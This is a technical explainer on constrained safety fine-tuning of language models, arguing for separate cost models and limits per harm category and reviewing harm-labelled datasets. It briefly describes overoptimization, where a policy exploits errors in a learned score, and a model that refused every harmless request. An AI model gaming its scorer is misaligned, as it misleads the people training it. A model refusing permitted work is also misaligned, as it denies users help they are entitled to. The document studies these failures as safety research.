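# Separate cost models and constraints for different harm categories in language model alignment

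## Why one harmlessness cost can hide a violation

Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback) fine-tunes a language model to give more helpful answers while keeping one learned measure of their harmfulness below a limit. That measure covers every kind of harm, from insults to terrorism. An extension of the method, still rare in published work, gives each kind of harm its own measure and limit. Much of the case for the extension is arithmetic, because an average over all harms can be well below its limit while one kind of harm is far above it. Why training would produce such a result depends on where the harmfulness scores come from and how training uses them.

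### Learning from comparisons

Two annotators rarely mean the same thing by seven out of ten, so preference learning asks them for something simpler. They read a prompt $x$ and two responses, and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts such choices into numbers. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that only the difference between two scores matters to the choice:

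$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A one-point lead raises the leader's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%.

A reward model is a neural network that estimates this score, typically a language model with its last layer changed to output a single number. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs, where $y_w$ is the response that the annotator preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. Adding ten to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward of zero has no particular meaning. This doesn't matter for helpfulness, but it does for a harm score with a limit on it.

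The language model under training appears in the mathematics as a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Reinforcement learning draws responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model and shifts probability towards the ones that score well. The usual objective, in the notation of Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, is

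$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference policy's probability for it. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

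In theory, the exact solution to this problem is a policy that gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising a response's reward by one point multiplies its probability relative to other responses by about 22,000. A small mistake in the reward model can therefore have a large effect on the policy.

Reward models make mistakes. In the Safe RLHF project's three rounds of training, the reward model agreed with the annotators on 76% to 78% of test pairs. A response can score well because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a search for high scores finds both kinds. If the search goes too far, the score keeps rising because of the reward model's errors, while the actual quality of the responses stops improving or falls. This is called overoptimization. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing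 Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, say that one purpose of the KL penalty is to protect against it. They also rescale the reward and cost terms during training to keep the language model from drifting into meaningless text that scores well.

A learned harm score has the same weakness with the sign reversed, because training rewards harmful responses that the score mistakenly rates low. Only experiments can show whether several narrow harm scores leave fewer such errors than one broad score. That question is separate from the averaging problem, which would exist even if every score were perfect.

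### Two questions for the annotator, one cost for the model

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, starts from a difficulty in labelling. Suppose a user asks how to become a serial killer, and one response is thorough and well organized while the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. An annotator choosing the better response has to weigh helpfulness against harm on the spot, and different annotators will weigh them differently.

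The Peking group had crowdworkers check each question-and-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, including privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse, and mark it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The workers then ranked responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement between workers was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference.

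The helpfulness rankings train a reward model in the ordinary way. The harmlessness rankings and the safety marks together train a cost model $c(x,y)$, which scores how harmful a response is. Write $y_+$ for the more harmful response of a pair and $y_-$ for the less harmful one, and let $s$ equal $+1$ for a response that the workers marked harmful and $-1$ for one that they marked safe. The loss is

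$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(c(x,y_+) - c(x,y_-)\big)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_+\,c(x,y_+)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_-\,c(x,y_-)\big)\big]$$

The pairwise term is Bradley–Terry again and ranks responses by harm. Alone, it would not determine where zero falls on the scale, as with rewards. The remaining terms set the zero point by training the model to give harmful responses positive costs and safe responses negative ones. A harmful response with a cost of $+2$ adds 0.13 to the loss, while the same response with a cost of $-2$ adds 2.13. Dai and colleagues derive these terms by imagining, for every prompt, a borderline response whose cost is exactly zero. Harmful responses count as more harmful than this one, and safe responses as less harmful. Both parts of the loss turned out to matter. When the group used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness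 improved far less.

The workers considered 14 harm categories, but the cost model's loss contains only a single sign $s$. Training therefore doesn't distinguish a privacy violation from an incitement to self-harm, and the model's single output doesn't indicate which one occurred.

With both scores in hand, the group's stated aim was to maximize expected reward subject to $c(x,y) \le 0$ for every response that the policy might give. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that, so they relaxed the condition to a limit on the average:

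$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le d$$

To solve this, Safe RLHF adds the limit to the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight $\lambda \ge 0$ on the cost. Training alternates between updating the policy to maximize $r - \lambda c$, minus the KL penalty, and updating $\lambda$. The multiplier rises while a running average of recent costs is above the threshold $d$, which gives harm more weight relative to helpfulness, and falls when the average is below $d$.

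The method worked on its own terms. The group began with Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, and ran three rounds with thresholds of 0, −3 and −3. Crowdworkers flagged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that such a result has no formal guarantee, and several later methods tighten the condition. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists one that requires a high-probability guarantee instead of constraining the average, and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. These changes affect how strictly the limit on harm holds, but they don't address how many harms share it.

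### What one average permits

Take a policy whose training prompts fall into three categories, with the limit on the overall mean cost at 0.

| Category | Share of prompts | Mean cost | Contribution to overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.6 | −3 | −1.8 |
| Privacy | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 |
| Self-harm | 0.1 | +4 | +0.4 |
| All prompts | 1.0 | | −2.0 |

The overall mean cost is −2.0, so the policy meets its limit of 0. But the mean cost on self-harm prompts is +4, and positive costs indicate harm. A separate limit of 0 for that category would expose the violation.

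The single multiplier makes the problem worse. Since the overall mean is below the limit, the update lowers $\lambda$, which weakens the pressure against harm in every category, including self-harm. If detailed answers to self-harm prompts earn more reward than refusals, training can push the self-harm cost even higher. With the other two categories unchanged, the limit starts to constrain reward maximization only when the mean cost on self-harm reaches +24.

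Lowering the threshold does not solve this problem. The policy in the table would fail the threshold of −3 that Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds, but training could make it pass again by lowering the violence cost from −3 to about −4.7 while leaving the self-harm cost at +4. Violence makes up most of the prompts, so a small improvement there can lower the mean more than a large one on self-harm.

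Whether the policy meets the limit also depends on the mix of prompts. If the three mean costs stay the same but the shares change to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the overall mean becomes +0.1 and the policy breaks the limit, even though its behaviour in each category is unchanged. The mix can change in practice. Dai and colleagues adjusted theirs at the start of every round, and from the second round they added prompts from researchers who had attacked the model on purpose.

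The example is invented, but experiments have shown the same effect across individual prompts. Peng and colleagues call it safety compensation. In their smallest example, a model answers two prompts, one at a cost of −10 and the other at +5. The average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of 0, but the second response is still unsafe. They then trained a real model whose average cost was already below the threshold, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training against the average limit made it no safer, while penalizing each violation separately reduced the number of unsafe responses.

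Their measurements of Safe RLHF models show a similar pattern. The version built on Alpaca-7B had a mean cost of −12.50, and the cost model classified 90.58% of its responses as safe. A version they trained from Llama 3.2-3B, a smaller model from Meta, had a mean cost of −6.92, but only 76.74% of its responses were classified as safe. Nearly a quarter of its responses therefore had costs above zero, even though the mean was well below zero. Here too, the cost model was more lenient than GPT-4, which rated 51.16% and 45.91% of the two models' responses as safe on a different selection of prompts.

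Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) report a starker case in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*. They aimed for the same average limit without reinforcement learning. The model they judged best had a mean cost of −0.58, which satisfies a limit of 0, but the spread was ±16.70. If its costs are roughly symmetric around the mean, close to half of its responses are harmful.

These figures are not broken down by harm category, so they show that compensation happens but not that it happens between categories such as violence and self-harm. The most direct statement that it does is in *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026), which treats safety training as a problem with one constraint per harm category. It argues that methods that collapse safety into one number produce a model that looks safe on average but stays relatively unsafe in a minority of categories.

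Audits of finished models confirm that a model can be safe in one harm category and unsafe in another. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found an average safety score of 73.2% over ten domains. Cohere's Command R came last overall at 52.4% but scored 90.9% on misinformation. The six best models all averaged above 83%, but none gave safe answers to a majority of the tests on privacy and impersonation. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) found that model rankings changed from one risk category to the next in a Chinese-language benchmark under adversarial prompting. Neither audit traces the unevenness to a training objective, and gaps in the training data or differences in difficulty between categories would produce the same pattern. Still, the results make it unlikely that a model with a good average is about equally safe in every category.

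### One limit per category

The remedy that suggests itself is to give each category $k$ its own cost $c_k$ and its own threshold $d_k$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c_k(x,y)\big] \le d_k, \quad k = 1,\dots,K$$

The constrained Markov decision process, the standard framework for safe reinforcement learning, already allows any number of costs, each with its own threshold, and a policy is feasible if it meets all of them. Dai and colleagues present this general version in their preliminaries before narrowing it to one cost, and they name further preference categories as future work. The general version is already used in robotics. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeVLA, a training method for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements,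 which sets a separate limit for each safety cost. SafeVLA is a precedent for the mathematics, but it isn't evidence about language models because its costs are not categories of harmful text.

Each $\mathbb{E}[c_k]$ needs to be averaged over prompts where harm $k$ could realistically occur, or the K limits can still hide a violation. The self-harm figure in the table is an average over self-harm prompts. Suppose the self-harm cost were instead averaged over all prompts, and responses about violence or privacy, which have nothing to do with self-harm, scored −3 on it. The mean would be $0.9 \times (-3) + 0.1 \times 4 = -2.3$, so the self-harm limit would hold even though responses to self-harm prompts still averaged 4.

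A limit on each category's mean cost is still a compromise. It is stricter than a limit on the overall mean, because if every category in the table had a mean of at most 0, the overall mean would be too. It is looser than the limit on every response that Dai and colleagues first wrote down, because within the self-harm category, a firm refusal at −10 can still offset a dangerous answer at +5. Category limits allow responses to offset each other only within a category, and how much that helps depends on how similar the prompts in the category are.

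A weighted sum of the K costs can also hide a violation, even with a large weight on the harms that matter most. In the example, weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 on violence, privacy and self-harm give a sum of +0.7, which a limit of 0 rejects. If training then lowers the violence cost to −8, the sum falls to −0.8 and passes, even though the self-harm cost is still +4. With any positive weights, a low enough cost in one category can offset harm in another. K separate limits rule this out because each cost is checked against its own limit.

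Weights can also be used without any limits, by training the policy on the reward minus a fixed multiple of each cost. Training under $K$ constraints has the same objective when the multipliers are held fixed: maximize $r - \sum_k \lambda_k c_k$, less the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues prove for one constraint that the right constant multiplier recovers the best achievable reward under the limit. Their argument extends to $K$ constraints, since every expected cost is linear in the policy's probabilities, provided that some policy keeps every expected cost strictly below its limit. In principle, then, well-chosen fixed weights lose no reward compared with explicit limits.

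A good fixed weight is hard to choose. Dai and colleagues tried seven on their single cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values improved one objective at the expense of the other (they call this "over-optimizing", which is distinct from exploiting a score's errors), and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller gains than Safe RLHF in GPT-4's comparisons with the original model. By the duality argument, some constant weight should have matched Safe RLHF, so the shortfall probably reflects a coarse grid or a benefit from letting the weight change during training, rather than a defect of weighted sums. A finer grid is practical for one cost. But with 14 harm categories, testing every combination of seven candidate weights would take about 678 billion training runs. Using one multiplier per limit, adjusted by the measured cost in its own category, allows the weights to be searched for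 within a single run.

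## Safety data labelled by harm category and severity

Setting a separate limit for each harm category requires a separate cost for each, and a cost model can only learn distinctions that are labelled in its training data. Four public datasets label harmful content by category. Three come from Peking University, where Dai and colleagues developed Safe RLHF, and one comes from the chip company Nvidia. Their labels show fairly well whether a response is harmful and roughly in what way, but they give much less information about how harmful it is in each category, which each cost has to measure.

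### How annotators produced the labels

In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) published a dataset built on the two separate questions that annotators answer in Safe RLHF. They collected questions written to provoke harmful answers, had Alpaca-7B answer each one several times, and used about 70 crowdworkers to judge the resulting question-and-answer pairs. The larger of the two releases contains 333,963 judgements of 99,734 distinct pairs from 16,851 prompts, with an average of 3.34 workers judging each pair. The workers marked 55.36% of the pairs unsafe. They also made 361,903 comparisons between responses for helpfulness and as many for harmlessness.

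Ji and colleagues first had workers judge safety and rank the responses in a single pass. The workers disagreed so much about what counts as a harmless answer to a harmful question that many of the rankings were unusable, and the researchers rejected every batch for two weeks. They then split the job into the two steps of Safe RLHF. Workers answered yes-or-no questions about 14 harm categories before they ranked anything, and they could see the safety labels as they ranked. Over two months, agreement in the quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The categories served as a checklist to help workers reliably label responses safe or unsafe, and workers never ranked responses within a category.

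The successor dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), relied more on language models. It contains 265,000 question-and-answer pairs from 44,600 prompts, labelled with 19 harm categories and three severity levels, and 166,800 comparisons. Models wrote 77.6% of the prompts, one category at a time, using 30 examples per category to produce requests of increasing severity. GPT-4 then proposed labels for each response, and 28 annotators made the final judgement. Agreement ranged from 82.3%, between crowdworkers and GPT-4, to 88.2%, between researchers and the project manager. Annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions before deciding, which may explain some of this agreement.

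*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to models that answer questions about images. The group gathered images from a web search engine, had one model write eight prompts for each image, and had several others answer the 32,000 prompts. Their dataset, BeaverTails-V, has 20 harm categories. Annotators disagreed about whether examples were safe because they tended to look at different parts of the same image, so the group added severity grades. Each response also has a safety score from −3 to 3. The group cites earlier findings that GPT-4o labels as accurately as people do, which suggests that it did much of the scoring. They report no agreement rate of their own.

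Nvidia's dataset, *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), is instead meant for training filters that screen prompts and responses. It has 34,248 samples, 16,880 of them prompts without a response. Twelve annotators sorted the samples into 12 core categories, with about 74% agreement. When no category fitted, they could choose "Other" and describe the harm in their own words. The team later condensed these descriptions into nine more categories, including malware and fraud. Annotators could also mark doubtful cases "Needs Caution".

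These annotators judged whole conversations, so a conversation could be marked unsafe because of the user's question alone. Ghosh and colleagues therefore had three language models vote on labels for the responses themselves. On a public benchmark, a filter trained with these response labels detected harmful responses with an F1 score of 0.753, compared with 0.511 for one trained with the conversation labels. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful cases found, and 1 is perfect.) A cost model also scores responses, so labels that reflect only the question would probably make it less accurate too.

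### One severity grade per response

PKU-SafeRLHF defines its three severity levels by the impact of a harm and by what it would take to deal with it.

| Level | Impact | Response needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight personal discomfort or a small, local effect on society, with no law broken | Simple personal measures |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, possibly death; hard to put right quickly and possibly illegal, but usually without severe long-term consequences | Government or professional intervention |
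| Severe | Harm to groups, such as mass casualties, large economic losses or widespread environmental damage | National or international resources |

The severity levels depend mainly on how many people a harm affects. One person's death counts as moderate, so a limit on severe harm alone would not cover a response that helps one person to end their life. The definitions don't always match the annotators' instructions. In one worked example, a response advises a pupil to beat a classmate with an iron rod. The official grade is minor because the injuries are unlikely to be life-threatening, even though minor harm is supposed to break no law. Copyright has no severe level, and human trafficking has no minor level.

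Ji and colleagues print a sample record from PKU-SafeRLHF that shows what the annotators filled in. In it, the user asks for the most effective way to break into a government database and steal classified information. Both responses recommend deceptive emails, and response A says more about what an intruder could do afterwards.

| Field | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety label | Unsafe | Unsafe |
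| Harm categories | Endangering National Security, Cybercrime | Endangering National Security, Cybercrime |
| Severity level | Severe | Severe |
| Helpfulness comparison | Preferred | |
| Harmlessness comparison | | Preferred |

The safety label is a single yes-or-no judgement over all 19 categories. The category field can hold several entries, and the severity field holds one grade for the whole response. The last two fields compare the responses on how well they serve the user's request and on safety. In this record, the two responses have identical harm labels, but the annotators judged B safer. Annotators have to pick the safer response even when both have the same severity grade, unless the texts are nearly the same. The record doesn't show whether B is less dangerous as advice on hacking, as a threat to national security, or as both.

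In a second record with a similar gap, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence, and the first response explains how. The response is labelled Privacy Violation, Economic Crime and White-Collar Crime, but it has only one severity grade, moderate. That grade could describe the bribery alone, with only a trivial privacy violation. It is hard to see any privacy violation, because the response suggests using an intermediary and a confidentiality agreement but reveals nobody's personal information.

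BeaverTails-V also grades the images themselves, with separate definitions for each category. Its grades aren't equivalent to those in PKU-SafeRLHF. For example, under cybersecurity threats, BeaverTails-V grades an image with a padlock symbol and no threatening intent as minor. A developer who combined the datasets and set a limit on "minor harm" would be limiting two different things.

### One comparison for every harm

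A developer could train a cost model for privacy violations alone on comparisons between two responses, as Safe RLHF trains its single cost model. A comparison would help most when both responses violate privacy and one does so more seriously, but the annotators judged all harms together. If only one response has the privacy label, it is presumably the worse one on privacy, so the comparison adds nothing to the label. If neither has the label, there is no privacy violation to rank.

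Response A might reveal a person's home address and threaten them, while response B reveals their address, workplace and medical history without a threat. An annotator could reasonably call B safer. A privacy cost model trained on that choice would learn to score revealing more about someone as less harmful.

Pairs of two unsafe responses are probably common. If each response in BeaverTails had an independent 55% chance of being unsafe, both would be unsafe in about 31% of pairs. The true share is likely higher, because two answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Some of these pairs are still usable. For example, when privacy is the only label on both responses, the overall choice can reasonably stand in for a choice about privacy. This assumes that a harm is absent when its label is missing, which PKU-SafeRLHF's rules do not guarantee.

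| Dataset | Harm categories | Severity grade | Comparison between responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 14 | None | Which is safer overall |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 19 | One per response | Which is safer overall |
| BeaverTails-V | 20 | One per response, plus one per image | Which is safer overall |
| Aegis 2.0 | 12 core, 9 added later | None | None |

The three Peking datasets therefore support a ranking by overall harm and a yes-or-no label for each category, while Aegis 2.0 supports only the labels. None of the four datasets records which of two responses is worse in a single category.

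The overall comparisons also reward more than harmlessness. In BeaverTails, workers were told to rank a safe response with advice, facts or legal grounds above a bare refusal. In the scoring instructions for Safe RLHF-V, a bare refusal always gets 0 for harmlessness, and responses that argue against the harm in detail get 2 or 3. This makes sense for a general measure of safety, but if two responses both refuse to reveal an address, a privacy cost trained on these comparisons would favour the one with the better explanation, even though both protect privacy equally well.

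### Rare categories, missing labels and disagreement

The yes-or-no category labels also have problems, one of which is that some of the gravest harms have among the fewest examples. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that child abuse and animal abuse are underrepresented in BeaverTails compared with violence. In Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues say that sexual content involving minors and threats need more data. In BeaverTails, a category that covered 1% of the unsafe responses would have only about 550 distinct examples. A classifier that never detected that harm would still label more than 99% of all responses correctly for that category, so ordinary training would do little to penalise it for missing the harm.

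The severity filter that the PKU-SafeRLHF team trained shows how scarce data can reduce accuracy. It found 85% of moderate harms but only 47% of minor ones, and nearly half of its "minor" labels were wrong. The published error rates imply that minor harm made up only about 3% of the test examples, compared with about 21% for moderate harm. The line between minor harm and no harm is also the vaguest, which may also explain some of the errors.

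Training on comparisons may take even more data than training on labels. When Ji and colleagues trained the image version of Safe RLHF on 5,000 pairs, the reward model ranked 82.2% of test pairs correctly and the cost model only 54.5%, barely better than guessing. The cost model needed 15,000 pairs to reach 79.3%. If a developer relabelled 30,000 pairs by category and they fell evenly into 20 categories, each category would have 1,500 pairs. If the cost models shared most of their network, examples from one category could improve the models for others, so 20 cost models might not need 20 times the data, but a rare category would still have few examples of its own.

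Categories also overlap. In BeaverTails, the labels for discrimination and hate speech have a correlation of 0.408, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. In PKU-SafeRLHF, economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, although most other pairs have low or negative correlations. Some of the overlap is real, because a racist insult is both hateful and discriminatory, but some comes from the definitions. For example, the BeaverTails instructions list money laundering under both financial crime and organized crime. When two labels usually appear together, a model has few examples from which to learn the difference, and its two costs may end up measuring nearly the same thing.

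PKU-SafeRLHF annotators may leave out a category if its harm is much less serious than the others in the same response. In the example from their instructions, a response involves serious violence and physical harm along with minor psychological harm and economic crime, but only the first two are labelled. A classifier for psychological harm would learn to treat this response as free of psychological harm. Aegis 2.0 has the opposite bias. If the three models vote that a response is unsafe, it receives every category that any of them assigned, so one model's mistake can add a wrong label.

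Ji and colleagues observed that a BeaverTails response with several harm labels is not necessarily worse than a response with one. They suggest this as a reason why, in one of their experiments, the average output of 14 category classifiers worked less well as a cost than the highest output.

Workers disagree more about rankings than about labels. In BeaverTails, they agreed on 81.68% of safe-or-unsafe marks but only 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons, where random choices would agree about half the time. Suppose two workers independently give the right answer with the same probability $p$. They agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so the rates correspond to $p \approx 0.90$ for the safety marks and $p \approx 0.73$ for the comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model trained on comparisons that are right 73% of the time learns a gap of about one point, even between a mild response and a terrible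 one. Real errors probably cluster in close cases, which would leave clear ones less affected. Still, if workers disagree more about privacy than about violence, the same threshold will mean different things for the two costs. Neither BeaverTails nor PKU-SafeRLHF breaks its agreement rates down by category, so a developer can't use the published figures to check whether disagreement differs between categories.

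### Where one category ends

Harms don't seem to fall into natural categories, which makes many of these problems worse. Overlapping teams made the two text datasets from Peking about a year apart, yet categorized harms differently in each.

| Harm | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, fraud, corruption, copyright infringement | One category: Financial Crime, Property Crime, Theft | Four categories: Cybercrime, Economic Crime, White-Collar Crime, Copyright Issues |
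| Self-harm | Own category | No category; closest are Physical Harm and Psychological Harm |
| Child abuse | Own category | No category; child sexual exploitation is a severe form of Sexual Content |
| Drugs and illegal weapons | One category for both | Drugs only |
| Environmental damage | No category | Own category |

A developer who wanted a limit on self-harm, as in the earlier example, could take the labels directly from BeaverTails but not from PKU-SafeRLHF, even though PKU-SafeRLHF has more categories. A limit on hacking would need the PKU-SafeRLHF labels, because BeaverTails groups hacking with theft and fraud. Under a single limit for that group, a model could offset bad answers about hacking with very safe ones about theft.

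Harm categories can differ even within one project. The *Safe RLHF-V* paper contains two lists of 20 categories that differ in their last four entries. One list ends with two kinds of horror imagery, pornography, and sexual crimes. The other ends with disturbing visuals, scientific misinformation, alcohol and drug abuse, and child exploitation, and has no general category for sexual content.

A category can also include content that its name doesn't suggest. In the BeaverTails instructions, the category for violence and incitement includes encouraging users to take part in demonstrations. A tight limit on that category could teach a model to avoid questions about peaceful protest. Ji and colleagues note that their crowdworkers had similar cultural backgrounds, which may have narrowed the range of views in the data. The Aegis 2.0 annotators all lived in the United States and may also have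 had blind spots.

Finer categories can still improve a model. When Ghosh and colleagues added their nine extra categories to the 12 core ones, their filter's average F1 score across several benchmarks rose from 0.787 to 0.803. They attribute the gain to harms such as phishing and malware, which appear in one of the benchmarks but not in the core categories. The gain is small, and the filter decides between safe and unsafe, so this is weak evidence for training a separate cost model for each category.

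## Turning the labels into separate cost functions

Annotators can label a fixed set of responses by harm category, but reinforcement learning keeps producing new ones, so each category needs a function to score unlabelled responses. A developer can train one cost model per category, train a single network with one output per category, reuse a moderation tool's category scores, or have a language model check responses against written rules. These options differ in expense and typical errors. With any of them, a limit on the average score works as intended only if the score separates safe from harmful responses at the right threshold and the average covers the right prompts.

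### One network per harm, or one output per harm

The most direct extension of Safe RLHF trains a separate cost model $c_k$ for each category. Let $s_k$ be $+1$ if a response carries the label for harm $k$ and $-1$ if it doesn't. The loss that Dai and colleagues used for their single cost then becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_k = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_k\, c_k(x,y)\big)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{P_k}\big[\log \sigma\big(c_k(x,y_+) - c_k(x,y_-)\big)\big]$$

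The label term uses every labelled response. The comparison term uses only $P_k$, the pairs in which the annotators' overall choice can be treated as a choice about harm $k$, for example because $k$ is the only label on both responses. Without such pairs, the loss reduces to binary cross-entropy, the ordinary loss for a yes-or-no classifier.

The main added requirement is memory. Du and colleagues already object that Safe RLHF has to train three models: the policy, the reward model and the cost model. With 14 categories, it would have to train 16. A seven-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so the weights alone of 14 cost models would take about 196 gigabytes. The reinforcement learning algorithm also needs a critic for each cost. The critic predicts the final score from a partial response, which helps work out which words raised it.

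A shared network avoids most of this overhead. It converts the prompt and response into one list of numbers $h(x,y)$, and each category computes its own cost from that list as $c_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$. Training minimizes the sum of the $K$ category losses. If the list has 4,096 entries, as in the original seven-billion-parameter Llama model, 14 categories add about 57,000 parameters, and one pass through the network gives all 14 costs. The critic can likewise have several outputs. A developer can also combine datasets with different category lists by computing each response's loss only over the categories it was labeled for.

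Sharing layers may also help with rare categories, which have few examples of their own, but if the shared layers represent a phrase badly, several costs may be distorted at once. Dai and colleagues trained only one cost model, so their results don't show which design is better.

### Moderation scores and written rules

OpenAI's Moderation API, an online service that screens text, needs no training by the developer. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) used it to make finished models safer by adjusting the numerical representation of each prompt, without changing the models' weights. The service gives every response a score from 0 to 1 in 13 categories, including threats, self-harm instructions and graphic violence. These scores could also serve as costs in training, which would require one request per sampled response. However, the developer has to accept OpenAI's categories,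 which don't include privacy or copyright. The service also flags responses whose score crosses a category's threshold, but OpenAI doesn't disclose the thresholds.

Written rules let developers define their own categories. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, divided a safety policy into simple statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology or criticizes the user. A language model, the grader, reads each statement along with a few worked examples. The probability that it gives to "yes" becomes a feature $\phi_i$, and a weighted sum of the features is added to the usual reward $r$:

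$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x,y)$$

The group chose the weights by minimizing a hinge loss, $\max\big(0,\; 1 + R(x,y_{\text{worse}}) - R(x,y_{\text{better}})\big)$, averaged over pairs of responses that the rules rank as better and worse. A pair's loss is zero if the better response scores at least one point higher than the worse one, and 1.5 if it scores half a point lower.

The method needs little human labelling. The researchers labelled 518 responses to tune the grader's instructions. To fit the weights, they had a model write four responses of varying quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. There are only about 20 weights, so a laptop can fit them in a couple of minutes. Grading takes more computation because the grader has to check every relevant statement for every response sampled in training. A request that calls for a flat refusal has about 15 relevant statements.

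The grader's accuracy depends heavily on its size. The smallest grader judged 43.8% of statements correctly, which is worse than guessing, while the largest, comparable in size to GPT-4, judged 93.6% correctly. With the largest grader, the method produced a model that reviewers found free of unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and free of over-refusal in 97.0%. A model trained on human safety ratings scored 100% and 84.7% on the same measures. The first version of that model refused every harmless request in the test set because the ratings contained too few examples of a helpful answer being rated above a refusal.

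These rule-based rewards are not yet category costs, because many of the statements concern refusal style and the weighted sum goes into the reward without a limit. To limit self-harm content, a developer could keep only the statement that the response contains disallowed self-harm content, and use the grader's probability that the statement is true as the score.

### Keyword errors in an earlier cost model

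A cost model can learn to react to alarming words instead of harmful meaning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (CS-RLHF; Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Safe RLHF cost model does this. In one of the paper's examples, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response recommends calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model gave this response a cost of 0.80, which counts as unsafe. It also gave 0.70 to a response that refused to help steal government data and called the idea "dangerous and unethical".

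Pandit and colleagues replaced it with a classifier trained on absolute labels. They fine-tuned the last six layers of Meta's small Llama 2-7B-chat model with binary cross-entropy on 2,500 labelled prompt-and-response pairs. The data deliberately included safe responses with sensitive words, such as an educational discussion of ethical hacking. The new model estimates the probability that a response is unsafe and classifies it as unsafe above 0.5. It gave the lock-picking response 0.05 and the refusal 0.35.

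They then trained their model on the Safe RLHF data and tested both models on 1,000 responses from the same source.

| Cost model | Safe responses classified correctly | Unsafe responses classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 44 of 466 | 534 of 534 |
| CS-RLHF | 444 of 466 | 526 of 534 |

The first row is hard to reconcile with the original results. It implies 57.8% accuracy, but Dai and colleagues reported 85.83% for a cost model trained on data from all three of their rounds. The gap might come from a different version of the model, or from a constant shift in its scores, which would push most safe responses above zero without changing the ranking. The result also weakens the evidence about keywords. If the model flags nine in ten safe responses, it will flag most of those that contain alarming words, whether or not the words are the cause. A cleaner test would score the same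 response with and without the suspect word.

Pandit and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the over-flagging: comparisons can overwhelm safety labels. In their example, a very safe response has a fixed cost of −0.9, and another safe response, slightly worse, has cost $c$. Suppose $N$ comparisons mark the second response as more harmful and $M$ labels mark it as safe. The loss is

$$-N \log \sigma(c + 0.9) \;-\; M \log \sigma(-c)$$

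The value of $c$ that minimizes this is positive once $N/M$ exceeds about 1.73. Five responses to one prompt make ten pairs, so Pandit and colleagues use ten comparisons and five labels, a ratio of 2. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison has a label term for each of its two responses. The ratio for the second response is therefore 1, which gives $c = -0.45$, so the response is still scored as safe. The example describes a risk for anyone who counts each label only once, but it doesn't explain the errors in Safe RLHF.

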